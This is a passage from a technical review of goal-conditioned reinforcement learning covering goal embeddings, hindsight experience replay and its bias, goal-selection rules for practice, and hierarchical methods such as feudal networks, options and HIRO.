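Agents were also tested with 2,000 additional, randomly constructed representations. Their success rate depended much more on the missing action information than on the missing value information. An agent with only the action information tended to succeed, even though it could not estimate how long the task would take.

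### Training the representation with the policy

The remedy is to train the encoder with the policy instead of with the value function. Training lowers the average of −log π(a | s, φ(s, g)), where π is the probability that the policy gives to a good action. The encoder can lower this loss only by keeping distinctions that help predict actions. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the information about actions that the encoder discards cannot exceed the gap between this loss and its lowest possible value. The proof assumes that the training data contain optimal actions, but in practice the data are ordinary recorded behaviour, and the method gives more weight to the better actions.

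The experiments used versions of HIQL, the agent whose higher level picks subgoals for a lower level. The lower level receives each subgoal only as an embedding. The researchers first removed the higher level and supplied correct subgoals from an optimal route. The lower level still succeeded much less often with the value-based embedding than with the one trained alongside the policy, although the value estimates rose along the route as they should. Bad subgoals and badly ordered values therefore cannot explain the difference. With both levels in place, the results were:

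| Task | Value-based embedding | Policy-based embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Drawer, window and other objects | 56% | 78% |
| Cubes, from images | 5% | 53% |

Each of the first four rows is an average over eight training runs, and the last is an average over three. With noisier recordings, the gains on cubes were smaller, such as a rise from 9% to 19% with three cubes.

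Keeping all the information did not work well either. When the researchers passed the whole subgoal between the levels, the success rate was 27% with two cubes and 23% with three. Without an encoder, the higher level has to predict every detail of a future state, including details that don't affect the next action. An embedding trained to predict Q, the value of each action, reached 42% and 32%. That fits the theory, because Q values can be compared to find the better action, while V is a single number for the state.

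Even with a better embedding, the two-level agent reached 42% with two cubes, while a single-level agent that learned Q and V reached 69%. The single-level agent's result fell to 30% with three cubes and 1% with four.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The number line example is consistent with the sufficiency theorem because the two involve different amounts of information. Under the theorem, temporal distances are enough for acting if the agent has the distance from every state to the goal. In the number line example, it has only |s − g|, the distance from its current state. An agent at 5 is 1 step from the goal whether the goal is at 4 or 6, so this distance doesn't determine which way to move. But position 4 is 0 steps from one goal and 2 steps from the other, so an agent that can look up the distances from neighbouring positions will move the right way.

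Hyeon and colleagues prove that a representation must distinguish every pair of different goals if it depends only on the goal and determines the exact value from every state. Suppose two different goals had the same representation. Their values would then be equal from every state, including the first goal itself. The distance from that state to the first goal is 0, so the distance to the second would also be 0, and they would be the same goal. This argument does not apply to the value-based embedding in their experiments, because that embedding is a function of both the state and the goal. It can satisfy its training objective by encoding only what determines the value from the current state.

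They conclude that a goal-only representation with exact values has to keep everything about the goal, including irrelevant detail, which appears to contradict the noise-invariance theorem. The results differ because their proof treats a daylight photograph and a lamplight photograph of the same blocks as two goals, while Park and colleagues treat them as one. If the two photographs count as one goal, the representation can omit the lighting, but it must still distinguish every underlying situation. For example, if a robot has to pick up a red cube first, the final position of a blue cube does not affect its next action, but a complete list of distances still depends on that position.

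Even a complete list has to be combined with knowledge of what actions do. Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, learn this knowledge as a separate network, u(s, a), which predicts how an action changes the state embedding. The score of an action is:

u(s, a) · φ(g), where u(s, a) ≈ γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

The value is a dot product, so it rises fastest when the state embedding moves in the direction of φ(g). An action scores well if its effect points in that direction. For the grid, the state embedding can have a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for every other cell, and the goal embedding can list γ^d for every cell. At the start, with γ at 0.9, moving down then scores 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.531 = 0. This score and those of the other moves equal the advantages calculated earlier for advantage-weighted regression.

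Park and colleagues found that extracting a policy directly from the dot-product value function did worse than training a separate value function in five of six tasks. In one task with several household objects, the direct approach succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 71% for the separate value function. Zemtsov and colleagues report that agents using their action scores had higher overall success on 20 OGBench tasks than comparable single-level and two-level agents, which suggests that the dot product was usable once the agent also learned what its actions do.

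### Exact distances in mazes

The dual embedding of a real agent is only an estimate. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether better estimates improve behaviour in OGBench's mazes in a September 2026 preprint, *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They used a shortest-path search on the map to find the exact distances from 256 recorded positions (64 in the point mazes) to every cell. They then replaced the learned embedding with these distances and left the rest of the training unchanged. The distances are exact for the map but ignore the posture of a walking robot.

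| Maze | Learning method | Learned | Exact | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | Weighted V | 70.9% | 62.7% | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | Weighted V | 46.4% | 46.3% | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium | Weighted V | 76.5% | 68.4% | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | Weighted V | 32.2% | 30.0% | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Simulated human, medium | Weighted V | 27.8% | 34.2% | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
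| Point, medium | Contrastive | 37.8% | 57.4% | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | Contrastive | 35.4% | 43.0% | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | Contrastive | 94.6% | 92.5% | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large | Contrastive | 82.2% | 80.8% | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine intervals include zero. Of the other three comparisons, two favour the exact distances and one favours the learned embedding. Each figure comes from two to eight training runs, and some intervals are so wide that a large effect in either direction could go undetected.

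The researchers then damaged the exact distances by adding noise once, before training, so that each goal cell kept a fixed vector. In the large ant maze, the strongest noise on long distances put the most distant goals in roughly reverse order. Success fell by 6.4 points with weighted V and 5.1 with contrastive learning, but neither drop was distinguishable from zero. They also gave each cell a vector of random numbers unrelated to distance. With weighted V, the ant reached 31.9% of goals using these vectors, compared with 30.0% using exact distances and 32.2% using the learned embedding. In the large point maze with contrastive learning, the damaged versions seemed to do worse, at 15% to 32% against 43%, but each had only two runs and the results were very uneven.

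A random vector can work because it still identifies the goal, even though it doesn't encode where the goal is. If the recordings contain enough journeys to a cell, the network can learn which way to go when given that cell's vector. All these versions are therefore close to action-sufficient, and the experiment does not contradict Hyeon and colleagues' results, where failures came from merging goals that needed different actions. A random vector would be little use for a cell that never served as a goal in training, because the vector has no systematic relation to those of neighbouring cells.

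### Improving the description of the current state

When Sakib and colleagues used the same random vectors to describe the agent's own cell, success in the large ant maze rose from about 32% to about 71%. Success was 65% when they used exact distances instead, so the benefit did not come from distance information.

These vectors require a map, so the researchers also tried features that need only the agent's coordinates. They drew 128 random waves across the maze and added the sine and cosine of each wave at the agent's position to its observation, 256 numbers in all. The ant's observation normally has 29 numbers, and only two give its position. With the added features and the learned dual embedding, success with weighted V rose from 32% to 84%. In a medium maze with a simulated human, success roughly doubled.

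The position features raised success from 16% to 71% even when the agent used the goal state unchanged. The dual embedding added another 13 percentage points, so the goal representation helped, but much less than the position features. Doubling the width of the policy network made no difference, and rescaling the two coordinates lowered success to 7%. The features seem to help because they make nearby places easier to tell apart, though the researchers have not established why this matters so much.

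This finding may also affect how to interpret attempts to adapt the goal embedding to the current state. In *DAGR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a goal-only embedding is the same wherever the agent is, so the policy has to work out what remains to be done. Their module uses the current state to modify the dual embedding. It raised success in all but one of the coordinate-based navigation tasks, but matched or did worse than the original embedding in robot-arm tasks. In their tests, the component designed to highlight differences between state and goal contributed little. Some of the gain may come from giving the policy another description of where the agent is, but neither study tested this directly.

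Sakib and colleagues found that exact distances had a clear advantage in one condition. They replaced the usual network input, which joins the state and goal vectors, with cross-attention, which uses the state to decide how much weight each entry of the goal vector receives. With weighted V in the large ant maze, success rose from 30% to 63% with exact distances, but only from 32% to 36% with the learned embedding. Better goal information can therefore matter a lot if the network can use it. When they inspected the weights, however, they found that the network gave most weight to positions near the goal rather than adding up distances to find the shortest route.

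### When the goal's encoding is the bottleneck

The clearest failure is an encoder that gives the same code to goals that need different actions. A policy that receives only this code can't tell the goals apart, even if it was trained with a good value function. Supplying correct subgoals, as Hyeon and colleagues did, is a practical way to find the problem, because if the lower level still fails, the planner is not the cause.

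An encoding can also limit an agent's performance even when it keeps all the information about the goal. Using the dual embedding instead of the complete, unchanged goal state raised success with one cube from 52% to 89%, and the two-level agent did better with a short code than with the whole subgoal. In these tasks, the policy has to find the relevant differences among several objects, or a higher level has to predict the code before the lower level can use it.

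The mazes were easier in both respects. Two coordinates specify the place to reach, every version of the code identified it, and the agent's description of its own position was the weaker input. The results of Sakib and colleagues are therefore good evidence against refining goal distances in offline navigation from coordinates, at least with the usual network input. They provide little evidence about robot arms or images. The researchers did not test exact goal distances with a robot arm, where Park and colleagues had found the largest gains, and cross-attention lowered success in the arm task with one cube. It is still unknown whether those gains come from the distances or from some other property of the learned embedding.

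## Learning from missed goals and choosing goals to practise

An agent that misses its goal has often reached another one. In the two-room grid, it can learn from this by correcting its estimates for all 13 cells after every move. A robot arm has infinitely many possible goals, and a recorded movement almost never earns a reward for a goal picked at random. Hindsight relabelling chooses only from goals that the attempt reached.

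### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. Their algorithm, HER, works as follows:

1. The agent chooses a goal and makes an attempt, with the goal as an input to its policy.
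2. It stores every step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. Each entry holds the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
3. For each step, it picks one or more substitute goals, such as states it reached later in the same attempt, and stores a copy of the step with each substitute.
4. The goal-achievement function recomputes the reward for each copy.
5. The learning algorithm draws random entries from the buffer and updates the value function and the policy.

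The substitution is valid because the goal affects which action the agent takes but not what the action does. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions taken in pursuit of a different goal, as Q-learning can. The agent also needs a way to turn a state into a goal that the state satisfies. For example, if the goal is a position for a box, the program reads the box's current position.

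Suppose an agent in the grid aims for (4,3) but walks from the start to (2,2), (2,1), (1,1) and (1,2), where the attempt ends with no reward. If (2,1) is substituted as the goal, the first two moves reach it. With all estimates starting at 0, γ at 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, the second move raises the estimate for going down from (2,2) to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Updating on the first move then raises the estimate for going down from the start to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.20. With repetition, the two estimates approach their correct values of 0.9 and 0.81.

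Some relabelled routes are poor. This attempt took three moves to get from (2,2) to (1,2), which is one move away. An agent that imitated its relabelled attempts would learn the detour. Q-learning instead gives moving down a value of 0.9³ = 0.73 for this goal, so the agent will prefer moving left, worth 0.9, once it has tried that move.

With a table of values, the agent learns nothing from this about (4,3), and every estimate for it is still 0. A network that takes the goal as an input may generalise from goals the agent has reached to similar ones it hasn't. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a random pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent will practically never reach the right one by chance. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task with up to 13 bits, and the same agent with HER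 solved it with up to 50.

### The 2017 robot experiments and what remains of them

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had three tasks: pushing a box to a place on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. For the final score, an attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for the puck.

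Over five training runs per task, DDPG, an actor-critic method, failed at all three. Adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited states led to some progress, but only with the puck. DDPG with HER learned all three tasks almost perfectly. To help it learn the lifting task, the researchers started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

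Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target did not work, with or without HER. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that some agents learned not to touch the box, probably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction lowered the reward.

Substitute goals worked best when they were states from later in the same attempt, with four or eight substitutes for every original goal. Only this choice came close to solving the puck task. With more than eight substitutes, performance fell because too little of the data concerned the original goals.

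Current contrastive methods, including that of Korniak and colleagues, still take their goals from later states of the same attempt, but have no reward to recompute. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) keeps the reward and refines the choice of goals. It favours substitute goals with a large temporal-difference error, where the current estimates most need correction. On four simulated robot tasks, its agent needed about a third as much experience as one using ordinary HER.

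### When luck decides the outcome

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by jumping over a ditch. The jump succeeds one time in four, and otherwise the agent is stuck in the ditch for the rest of the episode. A bridge leads to the same goal in six safe moves. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the jump is worth 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the bridge is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the agent should take the bridge.

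After 100 jumps, the agent has landed at the goal 25 times and in the ditch 75 times. Relabelling counts the 25 jumps that reached the goal as successes for that goal, and the other 75 as successes for the goal of being in the ditch. The relabelled data therefore contain no failed jumps toward the real goal, and an agent that learned only from them would value the jump at 0.9.

HER also keeps the original goals, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With four substitutes per original, the 100 jumps produce 100 updates with the original goal, of which 25 are successes. They also produce 400 relabelled updates, including 100 for the real goal, all of them successes. So 125 of the 200 updates for that goal are successes, and the estimate settles at 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.56. This is above 0.531, so the agent still jumps. Any jumps it made while aiming for other goals raise the estimate further,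 since they can add successes for this goal but no failures.

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) compares this behaviour to running red lights. In its grid example, one cell on the short route has a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER learned to take that route and succeeded less often than ordinary Q-learning.

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that this problem can be created in any environment with a finite number of states by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER always overestimates this action because, wherever the agent lands, the action looks like a good way to get there. In their experiments, HER learned to choose it every time. They also prove that HER has no such bias when actions have no random effects and every goal can be reached from every state, which helps explain HER's success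 with simulated robot arms.

One correction gives each update a different weight. In the ditch example, counting every success 0.4 times and every failure twice turns 125 successes and 75 failures into 50 and 150, which restores the true rate of 25%. Schramm and colleagues derive such weights from a formula. With half the goals chosen independently of the outcome, it is:

weight = p(g | s, a) / (0.5 × p(g | s, a) + 0.5 × p(g | s′))

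Here p(g | s, a) is the chance that hindsight will pick goal g after action a in state s, and p(g | s′) is the same chance once the next state s′ is known. For the jump, p(g | s, a) is 0.25. p(g | s′) is 1 after a good landing, which gives a weight of 0.4, and 0 after a bad one, which gives a weight of 2. If no goals were chosen independently, the denominator would be 0 for a failure, and no weight could correct for the missing failures.

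USHER learns these probabilities with a second output of the value network. In practice, it draws only 1% of the goals for its value updates independently, so the formula can produce very large weights, which the researchers limit. Performance was best with weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. This range is too narrow to remove all of the bias, but more stable learning was evidently worth the weaker correction.

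Blier and Ollivier instead avoid relabelling. Each of their updates treats the agent's current state as a goal it has certainly reached and raises the estimate for that goal, then adds an ordinary temporal-difference correction for a goal chosen independently of what happened. Because chance doesn't affect which goal gets updated, the method is unbiased, but its updates vary more, and it learns less efficiently than HER in deterministic environments.

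### Hindsight for language-model agents

When the goal is to move a box to a given position, a program can check where the box ended up. If goals are sentences, though, a person or a program has to write a sentence that describes what the agent did, and a wrong description trains the agent as if it had achieved something it didn't.

*AgentHER* (2026) does this for failed runs of language-model agents. For example, if an agent is told to buy the cheapest red kettle in an online shop but buys one without comparing prices, "Buy a red kettle" would be a suitable hindsight goal. AgentHER accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language models independently judge, each with enough confidence, that the run achieved it. It adds accepted runs to the successful demonstrations used as training data and drops the rest.

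These checks confirm that a run achieved the new goal, but not that the same actions would achieve it again. If the agent had guessed a discount code correctly, the run would still pass. The bias toward lucky actions can therefore also affect language agents.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled runs to build a knowledge base for the agent. A failed run provides warnings about what went wrong, and it also provides instructions once it is relabelled as a success at another task. Relabelling raised the share of successful runs from half to about two thirds, as expected from adding one relabelled success for each failure. The paper reports higher success rates with relabelling on all its benchmarks. BREW also runs the agent again on the relabelled task, and the new run may differ from the old one. The paper presents this variation as a useful source of new material,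 but a second run could also reveal that a success was due to luck.

Relabelling can also help robots that follow written instructions. Earlier work mostly used it to add instructions to recorded data. The method in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a task the robot cannot yet do and relabels its failures while it is still learning. For instance, a failed attempt to put a cup in a drawer may be a good attempt at opening the drawer. Training on what the failures did accomplish is meant to bring the robot closer to doing the original task.

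### Which goals to practise

Relabelling can use only the states an agent reaches, and those depend on the goals it pursues. An agent that practises only in the left room of the grid will mostly get better at reaching cells there. Colas and colleagues describe agents that choose their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them, which they call competence-based motivation. Knowledge-based motivation instead rewards an agent for novel or surprising observations and requires no goal.

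Several rules for choosing goals are in use, and they can disagree. Imagine a household robot with this record:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Times reached, including by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 98% | 98% | 4,000 |
| Lift a cup | 20% | 45% | 900 |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |
| Touch the top shelf | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Open a combination lock | 0% | 0% | 0 |

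**Goals at the edge of competence.** A simple version of this rule picks goals that the agent reaches between, say, 10% and 90% of the time. Here it would pick the cup and the coin. The expanding squares of starting positions in the DotWall study served a similar purpose.

If the designer has a particular target in mind, the practice goals should also lead toward it. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, choose among states the agent has already reached. Leaving out a term that compares starting positions, they look for the state g with the lowest score:

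score = ‖g* − g‖ − V(s₀, g) / L

The first term is the distance from g to the target g*. V is the agent's current value for reaching g from the start s₀. It is lower for goals that take longer, because the agent receives −1 for every step on which it has not reached its goal. The designer sets the constant L, which controls how much ease of reaching counts. The full method matches many target goals to different past attempts, so that the practice goals do not all come from a single run. On simulated robot tasks, agents needed less experience with this method than with HER alone.

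The formula is based on the assumption that nearby goals have similar values, which can be false when a wall separates them. In the grid, (2,2) and the doorway are both 2.24 from the target in a straight line. But (2,2) is one move from the start and the doorway is three, so (2,2) gets the better score and the agent has no reason to practise reaching the doorway. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may hold only in parts of an environment.

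**Learning progress.** This rule compares recent performance with earlier performance and picks the goals where the difference is largest. The robot would practise lifting the cup, which has improved by 25 points. It would ignore the door, which it has mastered, and the coin, which a rule based on success rates would keep choosing forever. Some agents use the size of the change in either direction, so they return to skills they are losing.

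Measuring progress takes many attempts. If the robot tossed the coin only 20 times in each period, luck alone would typically change its measured success rate by about 16 percentage points between periods.

**Rarely visited states.** The agent counts how often it has reached each state, or estimates this with a network when there are too many states to count, and favours those with low counts. One way is to draw past states with probability proportional to the square root of their counts. If the robot has reached the cup goal a hundred times as often as the top shelf, it would then choose the cup only ten times as often. Correcting fully for the counts would make the two equally likely.

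Seeking novelty helps little when almost every state is new. With 40 bits, an agent could visit a different pattern at every step for years and still be no closer to the one it needs. Andrychowicz and colleagues make this point against exploration methods in general. A rule that chooses goals only from past states also cannot select opening the combination lock, because the robot has never opened it.

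A language model can suggest goals from general knowledge, such as making a pickaxe before looking for iron. In ELLM, an earlier method, the agent queries a language model for goals throughout training, which is slow and expensive. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model write a reusable program that takes the current state and returns several goals, with priority weights that add up to 1. The language model adjusts the weights as the agent makes progress.

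They tested it in versions of Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. In a preliminary experiment, goals from such a program did about as well as ELLM, which the researchers limited to one query every 200 steps because of cost. But the goals had little effect during the first two million steps, and the agent was slow to reach difficult achievements such as collecting a diamond. The final method therefore also blocks actions that don't fit the current goals. The block is absent at the start of training, strictest 40% of the way through, and gone by 80%. This version matched or beat the other methods that used language models. Because it restricts the agent's actions as well as supplying goals, it is unclear how much the goals contributed.

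### Progress without success

The combination lock is a problem for learning progress too, because an agent that followed learning progress would have no reason to keep trying. After the robot has tried 900 of the 1,000 possible combinations without success, its success rate is still zero, and so is its measured progress. Yet the chance that the next new combination will work has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

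Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, use the lock to argue for a second measure, latent learning progress. Until the agent finds the solution, they calculate it as:

1 − (solutions tried / solutions possible)

After 900 combinations, this number is 0.1. Despite its name, it is the share of the search that remains, so a low value means the agent is close to finishing. It drops to 0 once the agent succeeds.

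To test whether people use such a measure, the researchers had 175 participants play a 144-round online game in which they made potions. Participants chose a potion, then tried to put the right ingredients in the right order. Some potions had 12 possible sequences and others had 24, and a correct sequence always worked. The researchers then compared several models of how people chose their next potion. The model based on past success and latent progress explained the choices best, with an average weight of 0.63 across participants, compared with 0.12 for a model that replaced latent progress with ordinary learning progress. On average, people favoured potions they had not yet mastered but were close to working out.

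The study tested university students, not artificial agents. The formula also requires a known number of possible solutions, a memory of those already tried, and failures that reliably rule out possible solutions. The game was designed to meet these conditions. If a robot fails to lift a cup, however, a grip one millimetre to the left might still work, so the failure rules out very little. Molinaro and colleagues say the measure needs a more general definition before artificial agents can make much use of it.

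### One hard goal and no curriculum

Much of this work assumes that an agent should practise easier goals before it attempts a hard one. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead had an ordinary contrastive learner pursue the same difficult goal in every attempt, without rewards or demonstrations.

Three of the four tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of them, in 600,000 episodes for each arm task and 400,000 for the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after this many attempts, averaged over five training runs:

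| Task | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on box | 3,197 |
| Block to other bin | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |

Long before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over. Its exploration slowed once it could reach the goal reliably.

In all four tasks, this agent did better than the same learner trained on a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard goals. This is evidence against a fixed curriculum, in which the agent draws evenly from a list of goals throughout training. It is less informative about rules such as learning progress, which change the goals as the agent improves. The result also conflicts with the 2017 experiments, in which HER learned faster when the training episodes had many different goals. The learning algorithm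 seems to explain the conflict. Agents with other algorithms, including one with HER and one with a detailed reward, rarely succeeded when Liu and colleagues gave them the single hard goal. The exception was a method that generates its own subgoals, which made progress in the maze.

Although the agent pursued only one hard goal, the researchers trained its critic and policy on goals drawn from all the states it had visited. Performance fell when they trained the policy only on the hard goal, so the agent apparently still needed to learn how to reach easier states.

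Liu and colleagues say they lack a theory of why this works. When they replaced the usual critic, which compares two embeddings, with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored effectively. This suggests that the embeddings drive the exploration. Korniak and colleagues cite later work by Bastankhah and colleagues (2025) that tries to explain how. In that account, the embeddings create an implicit reward that encourages the agent to explore until it finds the goal and then to repeat what worked. The effect comes from how compactly the embeddings describe the states, and doesn't require a neural network.

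Finally, Liu and colleagues gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored. They conclude that there are probably better ways to make an agent explore when it has no single fixed goal.

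## Hierarchies of goals and subgoals

An agent that cannot yet reach a distant goal may be able to reach a nearer one along the route. In the two-room grid, the doorway is 3 moves from the start, and the target is 3 moves from the doorway. With γ at 0.9, each half of the route has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. The whole route is 6 moves, so its value is the product of the two halves, 0.729 × 0.729 = 0.9⁶ = 0.531. A subgoal off the route gives a lower product. The corner cell (1,1) is 3 moves from the start but 5 from the target, so its product is 0.9⁸ = 0.430.

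Every cell on the shortest route gives 0.531, so the product alone doesn't favour the doorway. The doorway is a good subgoal because it splits the route into two easy halves. Only one of the 4,096 six-move sequences reaches the target, but an agent that searches for each half separately has 64 + 64 = 128 sequences to consider. Straight-line distance, which left the one-step planner pushing against the wall, also works in both halves, because every move along the route brings the agent closer to its current goal.

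In a hierarchical agent, a higher level chooses a subgoal and a lower level chooses the moves to reach it. If the subgoal is to reach a doorway, the higher level treats this as a single action that lasts several steps, while the lower level treats it as the goal. In hierarchies with more levels, each level's actions are the goals of the level below.

### Feudal learning

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, describes how a manager chooses subgoals to earn the most reward from the environment, while a worker uses ordinary reinforcement learning to reach them. The hierarchy can have many levels. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that higher levels use coarser descriptions of the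 state, so the agent learns at several resolutions of space and time.

In the simplest version, the worker receives a reward of 1 when it is in the subgoal state and 0 otherwise. Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the environment's reward from the lower levels completely. A worker in the grid can then learn to reach the doorway before the agent has found the target. The drawback is that the worker's reward does not depend on anything else that happens on the way. If one route to the doorway earns the agent a reward of 1 and another earns 10, the worker receives the same reward for either.

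*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought the idea to neural networks. Its manager chooses a direction in the space of embeddings, because a worker can more reliably shift the embedding in some direction than bring it to an arbitrary point. The worker's reward is the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the actual change, which is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. To train the manager, the algorithm measures how the embedding changed over a fixed number of steps. It then turns the manager's choice toward the direction of that change if the outcome was better than expected, and away from it if the outcome was worse. The manager can also have a higher discount factor than the worker, which gives distant rewards more weight.

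### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published a different design, the options framework, in 1999. An option is a skill with three parts:

- a start condition, which is the set of states where the agent may choose the option;
- a policy, which picks the moves while the option is running;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

"Leave the left room" could be an option that the agent can choose anywhere in that room. Its policy takes the agent to the doorway, and its stopping rule always ends the option there. "Walk right, and stop with probability 0.2 after each step" is also a valid option, but it doesn't describe a state to reach, so it has no goal of the kind a feudal worker has.

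The stopping rule affects an option's value. When an agent arrives in state s′ while running option o, the value is:

(1 − β(s′)) × Q(s′, o) + β(s′) × V(s′)

Here β(s′) is the probability of stopping in s′, Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing, and V(s′) is the value of choosing again. Arora uses this rule and adds the goal as another input to the option values. For example, if β(s′) = 0.2, Q(s′, o) = 0.5 and V(s′) = 0.7, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, which is less than the 0.7 the agent would expect if it stopped at once.

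A feudal worker can be given a new subgoal to make it do something new, although it may not perform well until it has practised, whereas an options agent needs a new policy. Feudal workers also have their own reward, while the options in many neural-network versions learn from the environment's reward, which is often not enough to keep the skills distinct. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that agents that learn their own options tend to end up with options that stop after every step, or with one option that runs for the whole episode. In both cases, the agent has only one level.

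### Training both levels together

The result of a manager's choice changes as its worker learns. Suppose the manager in the grid sets the doorway as a subgoal, and the untrained worker goes down, down and left, ending at (1,1). The replay buffer records that choosing the doorway led to (1,1) and produced no reward. Once the worker has learned to reach the doorway, this record is out of date, and a manager that keeps learning from it will undervalue a good subgoal. The manager could discard old records, but then the agent would need far more experience.

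HIRO, the algorithm that Nachum and Lee's team developed, keeps the old records and changes the subgoals in them. Its manager sets a new subgoal at regular intervals in the form of a change in the agent's state, such as 5 metres forward. If the agent then moves 1 metre forward, the program reduces the subgoal to 4 metres, so the destination stays the same, and gives the worker a reward of −4. In general, the worker's reward is minus the distance that remains:

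reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the move, and g is the change that the manager chose.

To relabel a record, HIRO searches for the subgoal that would make the current worker repeat the recorded actions. It tests ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate, it computes what the current worker would do in the recorded states and sums the squared differences from the recorded actions. The candidate with the smallest sum replaces the original subgoal. In the example, this would probably be (1,1), so the record would correctly show what happens when the manager chooses (1,1).

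A simpler method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), uses hindsight relabelling to replace the subgoal with the state the agent reached. HAC and HIRO give different results when the worker is predictably inaccurate. If a worker always goes half as far as its subgoal and the agent moved 2 metres, HAC records a subgoal of 2 metres, while HIRO aims to record the subgoal that would produce this movement, which is 4 metres. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two relabelling methods in a U-shaped maze with a simulated ant. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's did better.

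Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on the same kind of four-legged robot. In Ant Maze, the robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, walking straight toward the target pushed a block into the way, so the robot had to go around the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. The best policies from 10 million steps of training reached the target 99%, 92% and 66% of the time, respectively, while a single-level agent made almost no progress.

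A version of HIRO that used embeddings for its subgoals, as FeUdal Networks does, failed in all three tasks. The researchers built the FeUdal version themselves because the original code was not available. They attribute HIRO's advantage to its use of raw states, which gives the worker a meaningful reward from the first step, before any embedding has become useful. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well in the maze but clearly worse when the robot had to push blocks.

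Another way to avoid the problem is to finish training the worker before the manager starts. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) does this for an agent that must decide when to work with a partner. The worker learns by imitating recorded behaviour, and only the manager learns by trial and error. This suits the setting because the best way to pick an apple is the same for every agent, whereas whether to pick apples depends on the partner. Nachum and Lee's team also tried training the worker in advance, on random subgoals. This helped in a simple gathering task but hurt performance in the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages.

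### What relabelling leaves out

After relabelling, the record in the grid example improves the manager's estimate for (1,1), but it no longer directly provides the estimate the manager needs for the doorway, the subgoal it actually chose. *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called HTB. Like hindsight relabelling, HTB relies on the fact that a move has the same effect whatever the goal, so one recorded move can help estimate the value of any subgoal.

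HTB gives the value function an extra input, the number of steps until the manager's next choice. Suppose the manager chooses every three steps and the record contains a move from the start to (2,2). With three steps left, the value of pursuing the doorway from the start should equal the reward for this move plus the value of pursuing it from (2,2) with two steps left. When only one step is left, the update uses the value of the manager's next choice instead. A separate network corrects for recorded moves that differ from those the current worker would make. HTB combines these one-step updates with longer ones that still use HIRO's relabelling, and gives the longer ones 95% of the weight.

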